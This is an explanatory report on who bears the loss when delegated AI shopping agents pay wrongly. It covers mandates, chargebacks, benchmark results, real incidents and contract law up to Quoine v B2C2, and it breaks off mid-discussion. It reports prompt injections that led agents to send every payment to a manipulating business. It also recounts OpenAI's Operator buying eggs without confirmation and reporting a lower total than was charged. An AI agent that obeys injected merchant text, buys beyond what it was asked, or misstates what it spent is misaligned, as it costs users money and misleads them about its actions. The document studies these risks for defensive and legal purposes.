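# Who bears the loss when a delegated AI agent spends money wrongly

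## How an AI agent pays, and where the loss can fall

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal a user has set. Since 2025 those steps have included paying. The user types or speaks a request, and the agent looks for the product, fills in the order and pays with the user's card or from a balance the user loaded in advance. The user can be a firm or a person buying groceries. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* lists possible later uses, including business invoices and coding agents that buy computing power and other services for their own work.

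With older forms of automated payment, a customer who tells a bank to pay the electricity bill on the 15th has already chosen the payee and the date. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade body of American retail banks, contrasts this with an agent told to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a thirteen-year-old. The agent chooses the laptop and the shop, and the user takes no active part at the moment of payment. The white paper describes the user's authorisation as "prospective and conditional", meaning that the user gives it in general terms before the specific purchase has been chosen.

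An agent with general permission to spend can buy the wrong item or too many of the right one, or a fraudster can trick it, and the payment may still pass every technical check. Law, card network rules and contracts determine who ultimately bears the loss (the loss allocation) and whether the parties can undo the purchase.

### One purchase, from request to dispute

In a hypothetical order, a user asks an agent for one ink cartridge at up to $40. The agent treats the $40 as a limit on the price of each cartridge and buys 26 at $40 each, for $1,040. The user now has the one cartridge they wanted and 25 unwanted ones that cost $1,000.

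Six parties are involved, including the user. The developer is the company that builds or operates the agent, though sometimes one company makes the underlying model and another operates the shopping service that uses it. The merchant sells the cartridges. The issuer is the bank or card company that holds the user's card account, and the merchant's bank collects card payments for the merchant. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks and writes the rules they both follow.

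The purchase begins with an instruction in ordinary language, which payment systems cannot enforce. The developer's software has to turn it into a mandate, the recorded instruction and limits within which the agent may spend. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for such purchases, uses cryptographically signed mandates so that anyone can later check what the user approved. Wagman (2026) points out in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that the signature does not show that the agent interpreted the user's wishes correctly. The cartridge order goes wrong at this step, when "One cartridge, up to $40" becomes "ink cartridge, maximum unit price $40", with no quantity. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a safeguard in which the user sees and approves the structured version before the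 agent starts. The user would have caught the missing quantity by reading that version carefully, but might well have missed it in a hurry.

Next the agent searches, compares listings and chooses a merchant. It can then check out on the merchant's ordinary web page, as a person would, or send the order straight to the merchant's systems through a commerce protocol. VentureBeat reported that under the protocol OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe, the merchant, rather than the agent's developer, remains the "merchant of record" (the business in whose name the sale is made) and keeps responsibility for delivery, returns and customer support.

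At authorisation, the agent presents a payment credential, which is increasingly a token, or substitute card number. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, explains that in OpenAI's wallet the card network issues a token with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the user's real card. The merchant's bank sends the request through the network to the issuer, which checks that the credential is valid, that the account has enough funds or credit, and that the payment does not look like fraud. An order for $1,040 of printer ink can pass all these checks because none compares the order with the user's original instruction.

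Settlement follows, usually within days. The issuer pays the merchant's bank through the network, the merchant receives the money less fees, and the user owes the issuer $1,040. The merchant ships 26 cartridges, exactly as ordered.

After opening the parcel, the user can return the goods if the merchant's policy allows it, ask the developer for compensation, or ask the issuer for a chargeback, which reverses the card payment through the card network. The issuer credits the user, the network recovers the sum from the merchant's bank, and that bank normally takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with proof of the order and delivery. The law firm FBT Gibbons expects many early disputes over agents to be chargeback claims. Staff who handle chargebacks sort claims into existing categories, such as unauthorised payment or defective goods, but a correct delivery of 26 cartridges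 that the user's own agent ordered does not fit any of them well.

How long these routes stay open depends on when the payment becomes final, after which nobody can reverse it without the recipient's consent or a court order. A card payment remains open to chargeback well after settlement, but other methods can become final much sooner. Fortune (2026) described one alternative to card payment, MoonPay's PayBox. The user fills this wallet from a bank account or with cryptocurrency, and a Claude or ChatGPT agent can spend from it. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents seeking lower fees may move payments to new channels that lack the card networks' protections.

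Fault is also hard to prove because each party holds only part of the evidence. The merchant can show a valid order for 26 cartridges, and the issuer can show an approved charge. The developer has the prompt, the settings and the log of the agent's steps, while the user may have little more than their memory and a chat window. So the developer holds the best proof that the user asked for one cartridge, but it might also have the most to lose from a finding of fault.

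### Four kinds of wrong spending

FBT Gibbons sorts contested agent purchases into three groups: unauthorised purchases, plainly authorised purchases that the user may regret, and "misauthorized" purchases, where the user delegated something to a genuine agent but the result falls outside what the user meant to permit. The last group is worth splitting in two, which makes four kinds in total. Some misauthorized purchases breach a recorded limit, which can be settled by comparing records, while others depart from the user's request without breaching any recorded limit.

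The most familiar case is a payment by an impostor or a hijacked agent. A thief can steal the token or pass off other software as the user's agent. An attacker can also take over the genuine agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page or email that the model treats as an instruction. If such text had caused the order for 26 cartridges, the case would look much like card fraud. The boundary is not sharp, though, because a product page that merely misdescribes a pack size can also mislead an agent without anyone hijacking it.

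A payment can also exceed the limits the user set. If the mandate had recorded one cartridge and a $40 total, the $1,040 order would have exceeded both limits. Such a payment can still go through when the limit exists only in the developer's systems. In Luitel's example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 and not to buy it, but the agent buys one. The payment goes through because a general access permission the user approved weeks earlier still works at checkout, and the retailer can't see the newer instruction.

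A payment can also be within the limits but contrary to the user's request. The cartridge order is an example, but only because the software recorded the $40 in the mandate as a "unit price". If it had recorded a "total" instead, the same request and the same $1,040 payment would have counted as a breach of the limits. The developer's drafting therefore determines the category, and perhaps also who bears the loss. Wagman gives a larger example, a family holiday with a budget of $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel forty minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered.

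She names five parties that could bear the loss in such a case: a user who gave vague instructions, the company behind a model that misinterpreted them, a merchant whose own agent bargained too hard, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment firm. She writes that no rule currently decides which of them bears it. That slightly overstates the uncertainty, because a loss stays where it first fell unless a rule moves it. In a completed card purchase, that is with the user, who owes the issuer the money. The Consumer Bankers Association likewise says that American consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes.

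The last case is a purchase that matches the user's request but that the user regrets. The agent buys one cartridge for $38, and the next day the user finds it for $25 or the printer breaks. The agent made no mistake, and ordinary returns rules apply as they would to a purchase made by hand. The case belongs in the list because a user who regrets a purchase has a motive to say that the agent misunderstood. Agent error here means a payment that the agent had the technical power to make but that departs from what the user asked for. Without a reliable record of the request, an outsider may be unable to tell such an error from regret, so any generous remedy for agent error will attract some claims from users who only regret the purchase.

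### What an unwind can move, and what somebody must lose

An unwind right is a right to cancel a completed transaction, or change its price, and restore the parties to where they stood before it. A chargeback, by contrast, returns the money but does not by itself return the goods. If the user recovered $1,000 by chargeback and kept the 25 ink cartridges, the merchant would lose both the goods and the payment.

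Suppose the merchant accepts returns for a 15% restocking fee and the buyer pays postage. On a $1,000 order, the fee is $150 and postage is $30, so the return costs $180. Suppose too that the fee equals what the merchant spends on inspecting and repacking the cartridges plus what it loses on their resale. The merchant can refund the $1,000 in exchange for the cartridges, leaving neither side worse off except for the $180. That money is lost to postage, handling and the lower resale price, so a rule can only determine who bears the loss.

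| What happens to the 25 cartridges | What the user has paid in the end | Who loses the $180 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps them | $1,040 for 26 cartridges | Nobody; the user has $1,000 of unwanted ink |
| The user returns them on the merchant's terms | $220 for one cartridge | The user |
| The merchant takes them back at its own expense | $40 for one cartridge | The merchant |
| The user returns them and the developer covers the cost | $40 for one cartridge | The developer |
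| The user returns them and the issuer covers the cost | $40 for one cartridge | The issuer |

A return can also be wasteful. If the spare cartridges are worth $1,000 on the merchant's shelf and $850 to a user who prints a lot, sending them back costs $180 and gains only $150 in value. It would be cheaper if the user kept them and someone made up the $150 difference, which is one reason for an unwind right to include price adjustments.

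A mistaken ink purchase is easy to reverse because ink keeps and the seller can sell it to another customer. Once the flight in Wagman's example has left, there is nothing to return. The airline may have turned away other passengers for those seats, so the unavoidable loss can approach the full fare. How soon the user discovers the error therefore matters a good deal, apart from any legal deadline.

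### How far delegated payment has come

OpenAI's first attempt, Instant Checkout, launched in late 2025 with a 4% merchant fee that retailers disliked, and the company retired it in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* recounted this history in June and reported a new partnership with Visa. Under the plan, users would set spending caps, approval thresholds and merchant restrictions, but the partners left open who would bear the loss when an agent bought the wrong thing. Quartz (2026) noted that banks and merchants had already raised that worry, along with overspending and purchases that customers later dispute.

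ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November, and OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and that each approval leaves a record. The user in the cartridge example would see "26" and "$1,040" before any money moved, so the mistake would get through only if the user approved without reading. For now, the wallet is open only to adult subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan in the United States with eligible cards.

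Four days later, Woodward's *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) announced that Tasks, the mode in which the Gemini app carries out errands, was now free in six countries. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) adds that users can set a hard spending cap and that Google designed Gemini to ask for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". Google concedes that mistakes remain, and Rijo's *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (2026) notes that Gemini sometimes hands the final click back to the user. Simons's *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (2026) reported that by 3 December Google had extended Tasks to 184 more markets, though not yet to Europe.

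AI agents still place few orders, but the number is growing fast. According to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026), more than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, reports 197 times as many agent orders over the Black Friday period as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order this season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases, so a mistaken agent order may put more money at stake than an ordinary online purchase.

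PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that retailers are also deciding for themselves whether and how to let agents shop with them. Constantin writes that Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. Fraud filters elsewhere may reject legitimate agent orders by accident.

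The approval step will probably change. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time period. Visa's Jack Forestell, quoted in The Next Web, imagines an agent asking a user who has approved a thousand purchases, "Do you want me to just not check?" Wagman thinks the approval step should go, because an agent that needs approval each time is only a faster checkout button. If users agree to drop it, they may not notice a mistaken order, such as one for 26 cartridges, until they open the parcel.

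## How AI agents misspend in experiments and in use

How much users risk by dropping the approval step depends on how often unsupervised agents buy wrongly. The most current evidence comes from *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), which gave 12 AI models a wallet, a budget and 80 tasks that involved buying data, such as share prices and company filings, from simulated sellers. The agents made real but tiny payments in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), where settled payments are final. Software compared the payments with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the agent's expense report. In 26 of the tasks, the main difficulty was a dishonest seller.

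Five of the 12 models made no payment or budget error in any task. The other seven each made at least one such error in 5% to 35% of tasks. The table shows nine of the models, with the average cost per task, including the cost of running the model.

| Model | All tasks passed | Dishonest-seller tasks passed | Tasks with a payment or budget error | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 100% | 0% | $1.15 |
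| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.8% | 96.2% | 0% | $1.43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.8% | 96.2% | 0% | $0.28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.5% | 100% | 0% | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.5% | 96.2% | 0% | $0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.5% | 26.9% | 15.0% | $0.44 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 46.2% | 25.0% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 34.6% | 35.0% | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.0% | 7.7% | 32.5% | $0.07 |

The developer usually chooses which model an agent runs on, and a safe model need not be the most expensive one. GPT-6.1 Sol avoided payment errors at less than a fifth of the cost of Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Luna cost even less but made payment errors in about a third of its tasks.

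Two simple tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 scams that Chen and colleagues recorded. When a seller quoted more than its own listed price, agents paid in 60 of 343 cases. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had each made 12 purchases at $0.001 apiece when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Opus refused and bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010, while Sonnet paid the extra $0.001. Sonnet failed the task for paying twice, although its client spent $0.013 in all and Opus's client spent $0.022. These error rates therefore don't directly measure how much money clients lose, but paying twice for a flight would cost a client much more.

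The developer could prevent both errors without a better model. Ordinary software can look for an earlier receipt for the same item and compare the quote with the listed price before releasing a payment, and Chen and colleagues recommend both checks. The user could do much less, since few people would think to tell an agent not to pay twice. Confirmation by the merchant doesn't help when the merchant is cheating.

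The test has limits. The budgets were small, each model attempted each task only once, and BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also operates the gateway that all the models used.

### When the budget is only an instruction

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents keep to a spending limit when they bargain. Nine models, each playing both buyer and seller, negotiated the prices of 50 real products from a set of electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's estimated wholesale cost. The buyer had instructions to reject any deal above its budget, but no separate payment control enforced the limit.

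Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded its budget at a rate of 11.8%. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-3.5, 2.7% for OpenAI's more capable o3 and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Every breach happened when the budget was below the retail price, so the agent had to bargain the price down or walk away. Breaches are probably rarer now, since seven of the 12 models in the 2026 benchmark passed every task built around a budget. A developer can prevent breaches by setting the limit in the payment software, which then declines any charge above it.

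When given a generous budget, some of the weaker agents paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they disclosed it. Agents with more to spend also bargained less, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budget levels. A spending cap limits the worst outcome, but it can also raise the price the user pays. The developer could keep the cap out of the negotiation and give the agent a separate target price.

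Ambiguous wording can cause underspending too. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent set-ups on 291 shopping-basket tasks with coupons. The agents often treated "around" a sum as an upper limit, and when the user gave an approximate target, 36% of the baskets fell below the acceptable range. All the agents kept to the budget better when the request gave a cap or an explicit range, so the user could have prevented many errors with a clearer instruction. The developer could also have the agent ask what "around" means before it shops.

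### Poor choices within the limits

A cap does nothing about a poor purchase that costs less than the cap. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project led by Microsoft, studied such purchases in a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and certain features, such as outdoor seating, and the researchers scored each purchase as:

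customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If the average meal costs $10, a suitable meal at that price gives a gain of $20 − $10 = $10. The same meal without the requested outdoor seating gives a loss of $10, because its fit is 0 and the customer has still paid for it.

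The best models came close to the highest possible total gain when they had good search results. But all the models accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases. Businesses that answered quickly had an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones, so a better offer that arrived late would usually lose.

Customers gained less when their agents received longer lists of search results. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers.

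Bansal and colleagues also let businesses try to manipulate the agents by putting fake credentials, invented reviews, alarming claims about rivals and prompt injections in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the manipulating business.

Developers can prevent much of this by making the agent collect several offers before it chooses and by keeping a merchant's text separate from the user's instructions. The user can't judge offers the agent never waited for, but could review the final choice on an expensive order. An honest merchant could also read the requirements back before taking payment, which would expose the missing outdoor seating.

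### Errors that every user of one model shares

Some errors are independent slips, such as one agent misreading one page. Others come from a stable tendency in the model and affect every user whose agent meets the same situation. Suppose 1,000 users each place one order, and each order has a 1% chance of going wrong. If the errors are independent, about ten orders go wrong, and more than 20 would be very unlikely. If instead there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 agents meet a listing that misleads the model every time, either none of the orders go wrong or all of them do, though the average is still ten.

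Across the 2026 benchmark's 80 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine requests it received for a repeat payment, while Claude Opus 5.5 paid none of its nine. Because Sonnet's tendency is stable, a merchant that charged twice by mistake could collect a second payment from many of its users at once.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured such tendencies in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels before asking a model to choose one, so they could separate the effect of a label or position from that of the product's quality.

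A product's position strongly affected how often the agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop also had a large effect, raising a 10% chance of selection to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a separate test with otherwise identical products, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest in about 9% of trials when the price difference was small.

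These tendencies can change when the model maker updates the model. Between its preview and official release, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top row, and the products it chose changed substantially. If a company runs a shopping agent on someone else's model, its customers could receive different products without the company changing anything.

Sellers can also adapt to a particular model. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent. In three-quarters of the tests, the new description made no clear difference, but in one test it raised the product's share of purchases by 23.6 percentage points. A seller whose wording works on a popular model could influence what it buys for all its users.

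Telling the agent to ignore a product's position in the listings had little effect, but telling it to put price first made it more sensitive to price. The developer could shuffle the listings, or have ordinary software find the cheapest suitable product before the model chooses. The developer can also notice the problem more easily than a user can, because it can compare thousands of orders while each user sees only their own.

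*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes how a commercial arrangement could lead an agent to overspend. In its example, an agent finds an item at $425 and at $450 but buys the more expensive one because its developer has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. None of the experiments above tested for this problem.

### Three losses outside the laboratory

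In 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. According to the column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It then switched to the delivery service Instacart and, without asking, bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, although Operator reported $19.68. The columnist learned of the purchase from a card alert.

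The charge went to the card of the columnist, who mentions no refund. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked for confirmation and didn't. The company could have prevented the purchase with separate software that blocked every payment until the user approved it. The request was already clear, since it asked the agent to find eggs, not to buy them. But the columnist had logged in to accounts with saved cards, and removing the cards first would have stopped the order. Instacart could also have asked the account holder to confirm the order on a phone.

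The second loss was far larger, at least on paper. In February 2026 an OpenAI employee gave a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency. Within three days of going live, the bot tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X and instead sent its entire holding of one token, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026). The bot valued the tokens at about $250,000, while SolanaFloor, a cryptocurrency news site, valued them at $441,000. Both figures are probably higher than what the tokens could have sold for, because they made up about 5% of the total supply and selling so many would have lowered the price.

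The wallet's owner bore the loss. He had no issuer or merchant to ask for a refund, and no merchant had been there to question the amount. Only the recipient could send the tokens back. But the owner had not paid for them. ForkLog, another cryptocurrency news site, reports that strangers had created the token in the bot's name and given the bot its holding, so he lost a windfall, not his original $50,000. He was both developer and user, and he had told the bot to "make no mistakes". A fixed limit on each transfer, or a separate wallet holding only enough for tips, would have worked better than that instruction.

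*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a third case, in which an Air Canada chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in 2022. A tribunal later held the airline to the offer, so the company bore the loss from its own software's mistake. The parallel is only partial because the chatbot did not spend money on a user's behalf. Still, the airline could have prevented the loss by checking the chatbot's offers against its fare rules.

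### The missing loss rate

These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, lists the egg purchase, but calculating a rate would also require a count of the purchases that went right. The Consumer Bankers Association wrote in January 2026 that it was too early to say whether consumers' payment agents had worked as intended. Agents have placed many more orders since then, but no loss rate for live consumer use appears to have been published.

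Chen and colleagues report waste ranging from $21 per $100 spent with Claude Fable 5.2 to about $71 with GPT-6 Luna. These figures include the cost of running the model and count part of that cost as waste when a research answer is incomplete. Such research costs account for more than $19 of Claude Fable 5.2's $21, so the figure does not mean that a shopper would lose $21 of every $100.

Surveys of shoppers are not much closer to measuring how agents misspend. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI assistants suggest. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) covers a survey in which some people regretted following AI advice. Both concern recommendations, which a person can reject without spending anything. The same person might have accepted a rejected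 product if it had simply arrived.

In the simulated shopping, negotiation and payment tests, agents also acted without a user checking and approving each order. The tests therefore can't show how many mistakes a user would catch, or how soon users would stop checking orders carefully. Gabriel and colleagues call for tests in realistic use and industry-wide reporting of incidents, which could provide some of this data.

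Banks could not supply them from payment records alone. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that banks may not see what the shopper authorised. In the payment records, the egg purchase would look like any other grocery order.

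## When an agent's purchase binds the user

Whether the user owes the merchant anything depends first on contract law, not on the payment record. If the agent's order made a binding contract, the merchant can keep the money and the user must seek compensation from someone else. If it did not, the merchant normally has to refund the money and can ask for its goods back. Payment statutes apply their own test of authority, so a purchase can bind the user in contract and still count as an unauthorised payment.

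### A tool or a representative

Lawyers describe AI agents in two ways. One view treats the agent as a tool, like a telephone or a web form, so any order it sends is the user's own. The other treats it like a human representative, such as an employee sent to buy supplies, whose orders bind the employer only if the employee had authority.

Actual authority covers what the employer told the employee to do, plus whatever the employee reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who asks a representative to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier. The representative may choose one. But if the sender sets a $100 limit and the representative spends $150, the representative has to pay the extra $50.

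Apparent authority protects outsiders. If the employer's words or conduct lead a merchant to reasonably believe that the employee may place an order, the order binds the employer even if the employee had no real permission. The employee's assurance alone does not bind the employer.

In the cartridge example, no sensible representative would take the user's request as permission to buy 26. The agent therefore lacks actual authority, and whether the purchase binds the user depends on what the merchant had reason to believe.

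| The merchant's position | If the agent is a tool | If the agent is like a human representative |
|---|---|---|
| The user had linked the agent to their shop account, and the order looked normal | The order binds the user | The order binds the user, but the representative owes the user compensation |
| The user had linked the agent, but the order was plainly odd for this customer | The order binds the user unless the law of mistake helps | The order does not bind the user |
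| The merchant had only the software's word that it was acting for the user | The order binds the user | The order probably does not bind the user |

A card token complicates the last row, because the merchant could argue that only the user could have supplied it.

The comparison with a human representative fails on compensation. An employee who exceeds their authority can be made to pay, and knowing this encourages care, but software has no money and cannot be sued. A court that applied all of agency law would have to treat a person as the representative, presumably the developer, who may never have agreed to that role. The main statutes and model laws on electronic contracts avoid this problem by treating software as the user's tool, with exceptions for errors.

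### The American exception for errors

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted. Its definition of an "electronic agent" covers any program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says this definition is broad enough to include AI shopping agents.

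Section 14 covers contracts that such programs make. Under Ohio's version, reproduced in the legal database Trellis, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or checked the terms. A person can also make a contract with the other side's program. The user in the cartridge example therefore can't escape the contract merely by pointing out that no human saw the order. But under section 14 a contract only "may" arise in this way, and ordinary contract law determines its terms.

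Under the exception in Section 10, an individual can undo an error they made while dealing with another party's electronic agent if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the individual must promptly tell the other party and take reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroy them if the other party asks. The individual must not have used the goods or gained any benefit from them.

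Suppose a shopper ordering printer cartridges types 26 instead of 2 on a website that has no review page. They could send all the cartridges back and owe nothing, but they might lose the right to do this if they had already put one in a printer. The merchant cannot remove this right through its terms and conditions.

The wording of section 10 makes it doubtful that the exception protects people whose AI agents make mistaken purchases, although the Future of Privacy Forum treats it as available to them. The exception covers an error "made by the individual", and the user who asked for one cartridge made no error. It also concerns dealings with someone else's program, whereas here the user's own agent made the mistake. The official comment classes a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error and leaves it to the general law of mistake.

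The user could reply that if the agent is only a tool, its errors are the user's errors, just as its orders are the user's orders. That is fair but may not be enough, because the merchant's checkout probably displayed the quantity and total before payment, which gave the agent a chance to correct them. A court would have to decide whether a human must have had that chance. The user's case would be weaker still if they had approved the order on a confirmation screen.

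### When nobody expected the order

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. In the guide published with it, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

Article 7 lets the parties agree in advance to whom an automated order is attributed. Without such an agreement, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to place it. The factors suggested in the guide include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the result. In the case of the cartridge order, the developer controls much of the software, but the user started the task and receives the ink, so a court would probably attribute the order to the user.

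An unexpected result does not by itself change whose order it was. But Article 7 settles only that question. It does not affect agency law or any claim the user may have against the developer.

Article 8 then offers a way out, which countries may leave out if they prefer. It prevents the merchant from relying on the order if two conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the agent to do this.
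- The merchant knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The article covers systems that worked as designed, systems with a programming error, and systems that an outsider interfered with, so it could apply to prompt injection. It does not cover a person's own typing errors.

The user in the cartridge example should meet the first condition, although a merchant might argue that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes. The second is harder to meet. A merchant has some reason to doubt an order for 26 cartridges if it has sold this household two a year, but very little if the customer is new. In Wagman's example of flights booked for the wrong weekend, the airline cannot know which weekend the family wanted, so Article 8 would not help the family.

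Even the meaning of "unexpected" is open to dispute. The working draft *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers businesses three definitions to choose from. Suppose a small firm's agent places the cartridge order under a supply contract that allows automated orders for office goods up to $2,000.

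If "unexpected" means outside the limits in the contract, the firm has no complaint, because $1,040 is within those limits. If it means something the parties could not reasonably have expected, the answer depends on what the firm usually buys. The remaining definition covers outcomes that depart from the settings or objectives the user gave the system. Under that definition, the firm succeeds if its request for one cartridge counts as the objective, but probably fails if only the recorded mandate counts, because the mandate specified no quantity.

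The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* would give consumers more protection. The institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted them in 2025, partly as a model for legislators. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 requires the supplier of a digital assistant to let consumers confirm or object to purchases, or else to let them opt out entirely. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.

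That test appears to move more of the risk to merchants than UNCITRAL's does, because it focuses on what the assistant did rather than what the merchant could have known. At the same event, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University raised concerns about its fairness to traders. She also questioned whether the institute's "tool" approach differs from agency law, since the rules give assistants several agent-like features. The test does resemble agency law, because limiting which acts bind the consumer is much like limiting an agent's authority.

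The merchant might not bear the loss, though, because the rules also cover the supplier's liability to third parties. Tang thought some of the liability provisions might be too heavy for suppliers and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission likewise warned that some of the obligations could be too rigid.

### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known court ruling on a mistaken deal between two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned cryptocurrency trading. The judges believed it was the first algorithmic trading case in which anyone had raised this kind of mistake.

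Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, keeping offers to buy and sell open so that customers could trade. B2C2, an English firm, traded there with software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had largely written. The software normally based its prices on other traders' orders. In case there were too few, Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. He wanted the program to keep running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened in the market.

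On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own pricing program. The program lost its outside price data and stopped placing orders, and the existing orders gradually ran out. By 19 April so few orders remained that the exchange's software calculated two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The software then bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price.

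In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. At the usual price of around 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. The exchange had sold some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of one of the two customers, who held about 13.5.

Early the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine reversed the trades that day without B2C2's agreement, and B2C2 sued.

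#### Why Quoine could not reverse the trades

Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". In its defence, Quoine relied on a risk notice, posted on its website a month before the trades, which said that it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". Four of the five judges rejected Quoine's defence, and all five agreed that the notice had never become part of the contract. Quoine had posted it without telling customers that their terms had changed.

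The majority added that the clause would not have helped anyway, because it dealt with prices that the exchange's system had got wrong, and both programs here had done what their programmers intended. The judges also refused to read the clause as letting an exchange cancel any trade it found unreasonable.

Quoine's other main argument was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of it and behaved unconscionably.

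The majority held that the two customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The exchange had ordered ether for them at the best available price, and they received it at that price. The judges compared this with *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case in which a buyer wanted old oats and got new ones. A buyer's false belief about the goods does not undo the sale unless the belief is about what the parties agreed.

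#### Whose knowledge counts

The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case the customers' mistake was legally relevant. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Quoine suggested asking what the parties would have realised had they met on a trading floor. The majority called this artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through programs, giving up the chance to review each deal first.

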